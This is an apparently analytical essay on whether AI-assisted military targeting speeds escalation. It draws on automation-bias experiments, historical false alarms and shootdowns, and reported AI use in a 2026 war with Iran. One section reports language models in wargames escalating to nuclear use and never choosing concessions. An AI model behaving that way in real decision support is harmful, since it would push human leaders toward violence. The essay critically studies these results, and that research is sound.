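Requiring a person to authorize strikes can guard against software errors only if that person catches at least some of them. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice from software in an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft in pictures as their own country's or an adversary's, which is part of the fix stage of the kill chain.

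After five practice rounds, participants completed ten test rounds. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it.

Participants changed their answer after about 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, so many had good reason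 to listen to advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. Their main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. The public rejected correct advice in 45.1% and the cadets in 44.4%. On these figures, distrust is a much bigger problem than over-reliance, and the cadets are about as prone to it as the public.

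The figures for distrust are probably too high, however. Kahn and colleagues concede that people who keep their answer may be confident in it. The analysis also seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice agreed with the participant's first answer. The public sample received AI advice in about 45% of its 7,020 rounds, and half of all rounds were easy, which makes about 1,580 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include nearly all of them. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had been right from the start.

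The figures for over-reliance are too low for a similar reason, since the advice was wrong in only about half of the rounds. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. The studies find both over-reliance and distrust, but the evidence for over-reliance is clearer. The cadets changed their answer almost twice as often when the adviser had completed its testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the comparable public sample made almost no distinction.

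Research outside the armed forces also suggests that expertise reduces automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not tested experts on tasks from their own work. Studies that did find bias in such experts had much weaker evidence for it. Five of the nine studies that found bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly.

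But a real targeting cell differs from these tests in ways that could make over-reliance worse. The participants always recorded their own judgment before they saw the advice, a safeguard that Talbert recommends, whereas an officer reviewing target nominations usually sees the software's answer first. The advice in the tests was right only about half the time, and a force would presumably field software that was right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate. In the 2025 survey, most of the studies that found bias used prediction tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Guessing whether an enemy means to attack is closer to those tasks than to comparing the shapes of wings.

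Neither aircraft study isolates time pressure. Participants had ten seconds in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones, but the pictures in the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and the design can't separate the effect of the shorter time from that of the poorer picture. Comparing seven seconds with ten would also reveal little about an officer whose decision time has fallen from thirty minutes to five. The participants never ordered an attack or faced an enemy's reply, so the tests can show whether people notice an error but not whether the error would escalate a conflict.

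### Language models as heads of state

The best-known simulations with language models began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, a single model played the leaders of eight fictional countries for 14 days. The researchers tested five models, all now obsolete, in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and scored their actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of its actions in that scenario, none of GPT-4's, and 7% of the actions taken by a version of GPT-4 without safety training. None of the models de-escalated significantly in any scenario.

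Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B. A short instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. The score still rose during the 14 days, but it ended about 40% lower than without the instruction. Making the model's output less random cut the average score by up to 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result also shows that a model's behavior can depend heavily on a short instruction that somebody has to remember to include.

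More recent models used nuclear weapons far more often in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games at King's College London. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games escalated to the threat of a strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

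These numbers partly reflect the rules of the game, which rewarded escalating further than the opponent. In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain won the game.

Deadlines appeared to make a large difference. On an escalation scale that ended at 1,000, GPT-5.2's typical peak was 175 in games without a stated deadline and 900 in games with one. The deadline limited the number of turns but not the time to think in each one, so the difference isn't evidence about speed. A player that is losing near the end of such a game risks little by escalating. Payne also concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios.

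In Payne's game, accidents sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. This is a fair illustration of accidental escalation, but the game's designer set how often accidents happened.

### A president is not a sensor

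A model that plays a president in a wargame reads about a crisis and chooses how to respond to a rival, with nuclear war among the options. A model that sorts sensor data labels a shape in an image or radar signal as a truck or a missile launcher. It would contribute to escalation through its error rate, its speed and the trust people place in it, and a game between simulated presidents measures none of these. A force has to test a detector on pictures of logging trucks to find out whether it mistakes them for launchers.

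The simulations are more relevant to decision-support systems that use language models to recommend a response. A staff officer who asks such a system for options might receive the kind of advice that the simulated leaders acted on. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is closer to the target stage because its simulated conflict is built around targeting decisions, but it examines legal risk and harm to civilians, not escalation.

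Language models might also replace human players, which would make wargames much cheaper. Lamparth and colleagues tested three OpenAI models in their Taiwan game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, but the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9, respectively. The simulated team members rarely disagreed with one another, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. These models would have been poor substitutes for people in a test of whether a hurried staff still argues before it acts. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to compare them with human players before relying on them.

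### An experiment that would separate the two arguments

None of these studies varies the speed of one stage while still requiring a person to approve every strike. No such study was found among work published in 2026 either, though one may exist. SIPRI has held a two-day workshop on AI and nuclear escalation, built around three scenarios, with participants from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Such expert discussions can suggest what to test, but an experiment would have to run the same crisis at different speeds.

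Suppose two teams of experienced officials play opposing governments whose drones are close together in a contested area. The organizers vary two things between versions of the game. Both teams receive sensor reports, attributions and target nominations either within five minutes of an event or an hour after it. The drones either need a person's approval for every shot or may return fire on their own, which creates the conditions for a flash war. In every version, the reports contain the same facts and mistakes, including one false alarm and one attack blamed on the wrong country.

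The two arguments then predict different results. The percentages below are invented and show the share of games that escalate.

| Version of the game | If only autonomous fire matters | If only early speed matters |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reports, a person approves each shot | 20% | 20% |
| Fast reports, a person approves each shot | 20% | 40% |
| Slow reports, drones may return fire | 40% | 20% |
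| Fast reports, drones may return fire | 40% | 40% |

If both matter, either change would increase escalation, and the two together would perhaps increase it most. For instance, a team that wrongly blames its opponent for an attack might send its drones forward, where they are more likely to start shooting.

The organizers would also have to decide when the teams learn that the alarm was false. Suppose they learn this 90 minutes after the alarm in every version, because the proof comes from the other government and software doesn't make that government answer sooner. A team with slow reports hears the alarm after 60 minutes and has to hold back for only 30 more, while a team with fast reports hears it after 5 minutes and has to hold back for 85. The experiment would show whether the fast team uses that time to check the alarm or to act on it. But better sensors may also expose mistakes sooner,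 so a fair test would include games in which the correction arrives earlier.

Wargames need to measure escalation without relying on the organizers' opinion. Before the game, each team could write a sealed list of acts that would cross a threshold it considers important. With every order, a team would record whether it expected the order to cross one of the other side's thresholds. Comparing these records with the other side's list would show which orders escalated the conflict deliberately and which inadvertently.

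Holding human authorization fixed is difficult because faster software sends reviewers more nominations, which can leave less time for each approval even if a person must still approve every strike. Some games should keep the same number of reviewers, and others should add enough to keep the review time constant. If escalation rises only when reviewers are short of time, adding reviewers would help. If it rises in both cases, the cause is something other than review time, perhaps the larger number of strikes or how early leaders start making decisions.

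The main obstacle is the number of games needed. The experiment would need about 82 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%. Comparing only the two versions in which a person approves each shot would take 164 games, or 1,640 people with two teams of five in each game. The 48 teams in the Taiwan game, paired against each other, would have been enough for only 24 games. With 12 games of each version, the experiment could reliably detect only a rise from 20% to about 74%.

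A scripted opponent like the one CSIS used, with one officer playing each game, would reduce the number of participants needed to 164. That would be enough to test whether faster reports lead an officer to escalate before anyone discovers a mistake. It could not show whether two governments drive each other to escalate, because the script would make the same moves however the officer responded.

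## Incidents: where past errors entered and who stopped them

Wargame players know that nobody will die if they trust the wrong report. People in four real incidents had no such assurance. The first error came from software in some incidents and from people in others. In 1983, software reported missiles that did not exist. In 1988, a ship's crew mistook an airliner for a fighter. In 2003, air-defense batteries shot down friendly aircraft, and in 2022 a missile of unknown origin landed in Poland. Three of the four incidents killed people, but none widened a war.

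### Five missiles that did not exist

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker near Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. The Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites had reported a missile launch in the United States, and they soon reported four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the cause was sunlight. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen to reduce background light. But near the autumn equinox, the sun could line up with the satellite and the missile fields, so that high clouds over a base in Montana reflected sunlight into the sensor. The error entered at the find stage, when the software wrongly classified this real infrared light as rocket flames.

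Petrov had no good way to check the warning. According to the London research institute Chatham House, readings from other satellites in the system matched the first. That is hard to reconcile with an error caused by one satellite's angle to the sun, but satellites of the same design would have been a weak check on each other anyway. Poor weather ruled out visual confirmation. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radar showed nothing unusual. However, radar would have detected real missiles only some minutes later.

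Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* relays an interview in which he said he decided this in under five minutes, largely on a guess. He knew the system had flaws, and he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. The computer had given the warning its highest reliability rating, so he was relying less on the machine than on how unlikely such an attack was. Most alarms about rare events are false because the events themselves are so unlikely.

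Analysts disagree about whether Petrov prevented a war. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Pavel Podvig disagrees on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). At least three layers of command stood above Petrov's center, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognized the mistake. He argues that even if none had, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible, and Soviet forces would have launched only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

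A chapter by Petr Topychkanov in Boulanin (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, describes Soviet policy differently, as launching on warning of an attack. But it also notes that no other source supported the satellite alert. The radars could give Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. Leaders could therefore have waited for the radars and still had as much time as before the satellites existed. Podvig's account seems more convincing, but it still leaves a danger, because a preliminary command would have readied Soviet forces during a very tense autumn and the United States might have noticed.

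### The airliner over the Persian Gulf

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles, tracked the plane accurately throughout, but the crew came to believe something different from what the system showed. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew said and did.

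| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What people said and did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away | Crew label it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles away | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles away | The captain tells his superior he intends to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
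| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | The captain holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 11,000 to 12,000 feet, 16 to 14 miles away | The captain hears that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 12,000 to 13,500 feet, 12 to 8 miles away | The captain turns the firing key; two missiles hit the plane |

All 290 people on board died. The captain, William Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible air threat.

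The first error came at the fix stage. The ship had a device that read the identification codes aircraft transmit. An operator had aimed it at the airport, and it did not follow the plane automatically, so it probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. The code may well have been genuine, but the operator attached it to the wrong aircraft.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new data to fit what they already expect. Intelligence had warned of an attack that holiday weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, also cites a mix-up over track numbers. The computer had changed the airliner's number and given the old one to a US Navy jet far away, so when Rogers asked about the old number, he got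 an answer about the jet. The inquiry's log partly supports this, showing that an operator briefly called up the old number while the jet was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 knots, though it never flew much faster than 385.

Rogers tried to check. The crew broadcast about ten radio warnings, though none on the frequencies that air traffic controllers use, and got no reply. They looked for the flight in an airline schedule but missed it, partly because the plane had left 27 minutes late. Rogers also let the plane come closer than 20 miles because it was not emitting the radar signals a fighter might. Waiting gave him about two more minutes, during which his crew told him the plane was diving at him.

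Better information was available. The officer advising Rogers on air defense could have seen the plane's rising altitude on his console, but he relied on what others were calling out. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time. About 18 miles away, the captain of the frigate *Sides* had concluded that the plane was an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the crew of the *Vincennes*, which had superior radar, knew better.

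Rogers had also sought approval from his superior, who agreed on condition that Rogers warn the aircraft first. The superior had no time to verify the ship's report, so both relied on the same mistaken identification. A rule requiring human authorization would not have prevented the strike, because two people did authorize it.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors had mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, since an unidentified aircraft was approaching during a battle and was not answering. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The investigators wrote that Rogers might have held his fire if he had relied only on the data from his combat system. Crowe's argument explains why Rogers felt threatened, but Rogers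 never learned that the plane was steadily climbing, which would have made it look much less like an attacker.

The assessment stage also failed. At 07:19 the *Vincennes* reported that it had shot down an F-14. Crowe then told the public that the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported after the inquiry that both statements were wrong. If Iran had been preparing to retaliate, American leaders would have been defending the shot with false information for weeks.

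But Iran did not retaliate against the US fleet. Its gunboats broke off their fight to search for survivors. A US diplomat recalls in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) that the case came under the international civil aviation body, which gave the two governments a place to argue. About two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a UN call for a ceasefire with Iraq. Cox writes that the Iranians still believe the United States shot the plane down on purpose. So a government can mistake an accident for a deliberate attack and still decide not to escalate, especially if it has recently lost several warships to the same enemy, as Iran had in 1988.

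### Trusting the label

The *Vincennes* crew overrode accurate data, but a US Patriot battery in the 2003 Iraq war acted on a false classification by its software. Early on March 23, local time, it shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the Patriot's own.

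The software compared an object's speed, altitude and angle of descent with preset criteria. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A Board of Inquiry summary from the UK Ministry of Defence concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado should also have answered an electronic signal to identify itself as friendly, which could have corrected the software's mistake. It sent no answer, probably because its equipment had lost power, though the crew thought it was working.

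FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", meaning that it was working on its own, without its full communications equipment. The Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon, because its operators still had to decide whether to fire. They had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal adds that they were newly trained and had up to 50 tracks to monitor, and that their battery had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before.

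The British board found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. This training gave the operators little reason to hesitate. The board also found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been a useful check, but a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew in the meantime.

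US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the British plane's equipment and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). But Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior British defense minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Caplin's explanation is more persuasive, because the missing signal would have mattered less if the criteria had been tighter or the crew had waited.

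On April 2 another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the shooting as a misclassification followed by human approval to fire. In both shootings, a person accepted an error from the fix stage, which let it pass through the engage stage.

Neither shooting could easily have escalated, since the victims were on the same side as the battery. Britain investigated and went on fighting alongside the United States. The Patriot cases are therefore good evidence of how a machine's error can kill people, but almost none of how an enemy would respond. The system could have given the same label to a plane from a neutral neighboring country.

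It is hard to recommend simply that crews trust their machines more or less, because more trust might have saved the airliner in the *Vincennes* case while less might have saved the Tornado in the Patriot case. Both crews would have benefited from a quick way to test the claim that mattered most, which was that the airliner was descending or that the Tornado was a missile. After the 1988 inquiry, the US defense secretary promised to modify the displays on Aegis cruisers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

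### Whose missile hit Poland?

On the afternoon of November 15, 2022, a missile killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village a few kilometers from Ukraine. Russia fired dozens of missiles at Ukraine that day. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. It was therefore urgent to find out who had fired the missile and whether they had meant to hit Poland.

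The Associated Press, citing a senior US intelligence official, initially reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but later withdrew the story. Poland summoned the Russian ambassador and put some military units on higher alert. Its foreign ministry described the missile as Russian-made, but that did not establish who had fired it, because Ukraine also used Soviet-designed missiles.

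Radar tracks and wreckage provided better evidence. Within about half a day, President Biden said the trajectory made it unlikely that the missile had come from Russia. On November 16, Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defense missile and that they saw no sign of a deliberate attack. Ukraine's president at first insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian. Poland considered requesting formal NATO consultations but decided against it.

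The machines seem to have worked fairly well after the missile hit Poland, since radar data helped correct what an official had told a reporter. Leaders also had time to use the data, because nobody had to shoot within a minute to save a ship or a radar, and no second missile hit Poland while they were deciding.

The accusation against Russia might not have led to war even if it had been correct. When Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft shot some down and Poland asked for consultations, but the alliance did not attack Russia. Caution about fighting a nuclear power might have contained the 2022 incident even without the correction, though the correction made that caution much easier to defend in public.

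### Time, a second source or reluctance

The table uses the Tornado for 2003, because its record is fuller than that of the Navy jet.

| Incident | Where the first error entered | Time to decide | Independent information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet false warning, 1983 | Find | Petrov took under 5 minutes | Ground radar, which showed no attack | No launch |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Fix | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Another ship's judgment, which nobody passed on | 290 deaths, no wider war |
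| Tornado, 2003 | Fix | About 1 minute | The plane's identification signal, which failed | 2 deaths, among allies |
| Przewodów, 2022 | Attribution | About a day | Radar tracks and wreckage | 2 deaths, no wider war |

The crews that fired had the least time, which fits the view that speed is dangerous. But they also believed they were about to be hit, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of a short deadline from that of fear. Petrov decided almost as quickly as Rogers did, but radar data and his superiors might still have corrected a mistake in the next few minutes, whereas nobody could correct Rogers once the missiles had left the ship.

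Extra time helped only when it brought better information. Rogers gained two minutes but heard worse reports. The Patriot crew would probably have seen the label change if it had waited longer. In 1979, when US warning computers falsely showed a Soviet attack, officers checked early-warning satellites, which had detected no launches. *False alarm, nuclear danger* argues that the most important use of these satellites has been to assure leaders that nobody has fired. A year after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite with a very different view of the American missile fields, so that sunlight could not produce false signals in both views at once.

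An independent source is therefore the best explanation for why some errors went no further, but it does not fully explain Petrov's decision. He decided before the radars could have settled the question, guided by his belief that a real attack would be much larger. Expectations influenced the *Vincennes* crew just as strongly, but they expected an attack. Petrov's reasoning would have led him to the wrong conclusion if an enemy had planned a small first strike.

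The historical record also makes it hard to say how often such safeguards work. The known nuclear scares all ended safely, since a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left few historians to study it. Many minor scares remain obscure, and Podvig says false alarms happened all the time. Accidents that kill hundreds of people do produce long inquiries, but the armed force responsible often conducts them. The public version of the *Vincennes* inquiry at first omitted that the ship had entered Iranian waters.

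None of the systems in 1983, 1988 or 2003 relied on modern machine learning, and Aegis also left people to identify the type of aircraft. Newer software might have labeled Flight 655 an airliner and prevented the shootdown. It might also have labeled it an F-14 with high confidence, and the officer who suggested it was an airliner would then have had to dispute the software's label as well as his colleagues' judgment. Horowitz worries that automation bias would make a future officer in Petrov's position less likely to suspect an error.

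Political reluctance to escalate helped keep the shooting down of Flight 655 from leading to a larger war, but only after everyone aboard had died. The same happened three weeks before Petrov's alarm, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. Soviet controllers had confused it with an American spy plane. All 269 people on board died, including a member of the US Congress. President Reagan called it a massacre, but the United States did not respond with force.

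These cases support the historians who doubt that accidents start wars, and they are evidence against any claim that one fatal machine error will set off a chain of retaliation. They are weaker evidence about a fast campaign, in which errors might come one after another, because after each deadly incident the government that had lost people could decide what to do without being struck again in the meantime.

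## Field evidence: AI-assisted targeting in Iran and other recent wars

In the incidents from 1983 to 2022, each injured government had time to respond before anyone hit it again. Iran's government had almost no time to do so after the US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the joint US-Israeli attack struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from the US company Palantir.

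The table shows what AI does at each stage of the kill chain in current wars. The Iran entries come from senior US officials cited by Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and from remarks by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, in The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. The Ukraine entries come from the country's Ministry of Defence and from drone makers interviewed for Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*.

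| Stage | What AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Ukraine's Avengers system picks out enemy equipment in video; US tools sift large amounts of data on Iran in seconds | Commanders choose where to look, and analysts judge what the software flags |
| Fix | Maven combines data from many sources and identifies objects | Under US doctrine, a person decides whether the identification is good enough |
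| Track | Ukraine's ministry credits AI with faster tracking | Staff choose which sensors stay on a target |
| Target | Maven identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons | Officers at Central Command, who work from the software's recommendations |
| Engage | Automatic targeting helps some Ukrainian drones; Russia has fielded munitions that identify targets without an operator | A person, according to Cooper and the Ukrainian drone makers; for the Russian munitions, possibly nobody after launch |
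| Assess | Neither the US officials nor Ukraine's ministry name a particular use | Analysts and commanders |

Most of these statements come from governments and companies with an interest in stressing human control, and few include error rates. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. The software may have improved since, but *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made US targeting more accurate or reduced civilian harm.

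*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, an advocacy group that counts civilian deaths, follows a fictional strike through six stages. An invented man called Christo carries his phone into a watched area. Software translates his text message as "launching soon" and rates him 7 out of 10 for likely membership of the enemy army, based on his online contacts, calls and movements. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. The story illustrates how one program's mistake can become evidence for the next program, but not how often this happens. Airwars adds that advanced militaries use such technology in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, but this statement includes neither the rate of target nomination in Gaza nor an account of how carefully anyone reviewed the targets there.

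### A thousand targets on the first day

In the first month, 13,000 targets were struck in Iran, an average of about 430 a day. More than twice that many were struck on the first day. According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, 1,000 targets a day is ten times the number that US forces could process before they had Maven.

These figures don't show how long anyone spent on each target. Just Security writes that US forces "selected" the 1,000 targets in 24 hours, while O'Connor writes that the attackers struck that many in that time. The difference matters because planners can spend weeks on a list of targets that forces then strike in a day.

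There are signs of haste before the attack, however. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarizes Bloomberg's interviews with people involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The interviewees said that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff far less time to finalize targets than in earlier conflicts. They also said that staff used Maven to complete work on target lists in minutes that used to take hours.

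*How AI speeds "kill chain" in US attacks on Iran* (Akita, 2026) cites a think tank linked to the United Arab Emirates as saying that the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, took 11 minutes and 23 seconds from target acquisition to completion. The 2003 strike on a Baghdad neighborhood that missed Saddam Hussein took about an hour. The shorter figure is hard to assess because it leaves out the decision to kill a head of state, which somebody must have made before the timing began, and the earlier intelligence work. The think tank says software did that work in about 90 minutes, instead of the 100 days that 328 analysts would have needed.

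Public statements about who authorized the strikes are firm but general. Cooper said that humans always make the final call on targets. President Trump told Time magazine in April that he wouldn't let AI make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. Neither statement gives the rank of the officers who approved ordinary strikes, how much time they had, or what share of nominated targets they rejected.

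### How the war widened

The war began with Trump's order to attack. Software made a larger opening attack possible and may have made the war look easier to win. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, fast targeting made leaders overconfident and so encouraged escalation before anyone had nominated a target. But Feldstein is an outside critic interpreting the result, and he was not present when Trump decided.

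The killing of Khamenei on the first day was the sharpest escalation of the opening attack. If software helped locate him while he was within reach, it gave the attackers an opportunity they might otherwise have missed. But taking it was a political choice, and the people who made that choice can hardly have thought Iran would tolerate the death of its leader. The escalation was therefore deliberate, however quickly the strike was carried out.

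Iran then widened the war, and by March 4 it had retaliated with strikes across the region. UN investigators condemned these strikes along with the American and Israeli attacks (Le Poidevin, 2026). A week later, the Council on Foreign Relations noted that deaths were still rising across the wider region. A slower campaign would probably have provoked retaliation too, because Iran had lost its leader and was under attack by two countries.

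The pace of the attack could still have affected the form or timing of Iran's response. Cooper said in March that AI tools helped US leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". That speed would also leave an enemy too little time to signal restraint. This would matter more if Iran's new leaders had wanted to hold back, but there is no sign that they did.

Leaders were also able to stop the campaign, at least for a while. A US law limits how long a president can keep forces in hostilities without approval from Congress. Around the beginning of May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that its deadline did not apply because there was a ceasefire with Iran. The pause is evidence against the idea that a campaign with fast target nomination continues regardless of what governments want.

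In July, according to O'Connor, Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted", but in late November Iran was still striking US forces in the region and attacking the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction that AI might make wars longer and less decisive. However, they expected enemies to achieve this partly by corrupting data, and Iran seems to have done it by continuing to fight.

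The list of targets in Iran ran low, which also complicates the worry that software will widen a campaign by supplying an endless list. The pressure to widen a campaign might be strongest when a force has already hit the obvious targets and still has plenty of weapons. O'Connor describes the shortage but does not mention any decision to add less important sites because of it.

| When | What changed | Likely part played by speed |
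|---|---|---|
| February 28 | The United States and Israel attack and kill Khamenei | Allowed a larger attack and may have created the opportunity to kill him; leaders chose to do both |
| By March 4 | Iran strikes targets across the region | Iran had strong reasons to retaliate at any speed |
| By about the beginning of May | Ceasefire | None evident; leaders were able to stop |
| July | Cooper reports that the target list is mostly exhausted | Fast striking probably used up the list sooner |
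| November | Iran is still attacking US forces and tankers | None evident; neither side had achieved a settlement |

Political decisions are enough to explain each of these steps. To show that speed caused one of them, historians would need more specific evidence, such as a record of Iranian commanders firing early because they expected to lose their launchers within the hour. Iran's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council in November that new military technology raises the risk of escalation and miscalculation. But his government is a party to the war, and he gives no example of a miscalculation in the remarks O'Connor quotes.

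The war also does not test the fear that better tracking could push a nuclear power to use its weapons before it loses them, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

### The school in Minab

At about 11:20 on the first morning of the war, a cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had begun sending children home, but parents had received perhaps half an hour's notice, and many had not yet arrived. The principal moved a group of students to the prayer room for shelter. A second missile hit that part of the building less than a minute after the first, and only a few of the children there survived.

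Airwars (2026) identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and recorded at least 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same totals for the dead. In April the local Iranian prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156. Many early reports used a figure of 175, which came from Iranian state media.

The building had once belonged to a neighboring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, playground markings and a soccer pitch. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The school was also easy to find online, according to The Business Standard's visual investigation of the attack, *Bombed Iranian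 girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

Officers at Central Command set the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11, citing people who had heard the preliminary findings of a military inquiry. The Washington Post (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. The error arose in the fix stage of the kill chain, where an old identification had gone uncorrected for years, and then passed through the target stage. The missiles seem to have hit the building the officers had chosen.

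Trump first suggested that Iran was responsible. The inquiry preliminarily found that the United States was responsible, and the Pentagon then opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. On May 19 Cooper said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the base. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Bloomberg reported in October that Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. The findings were still unpublished on November 26.

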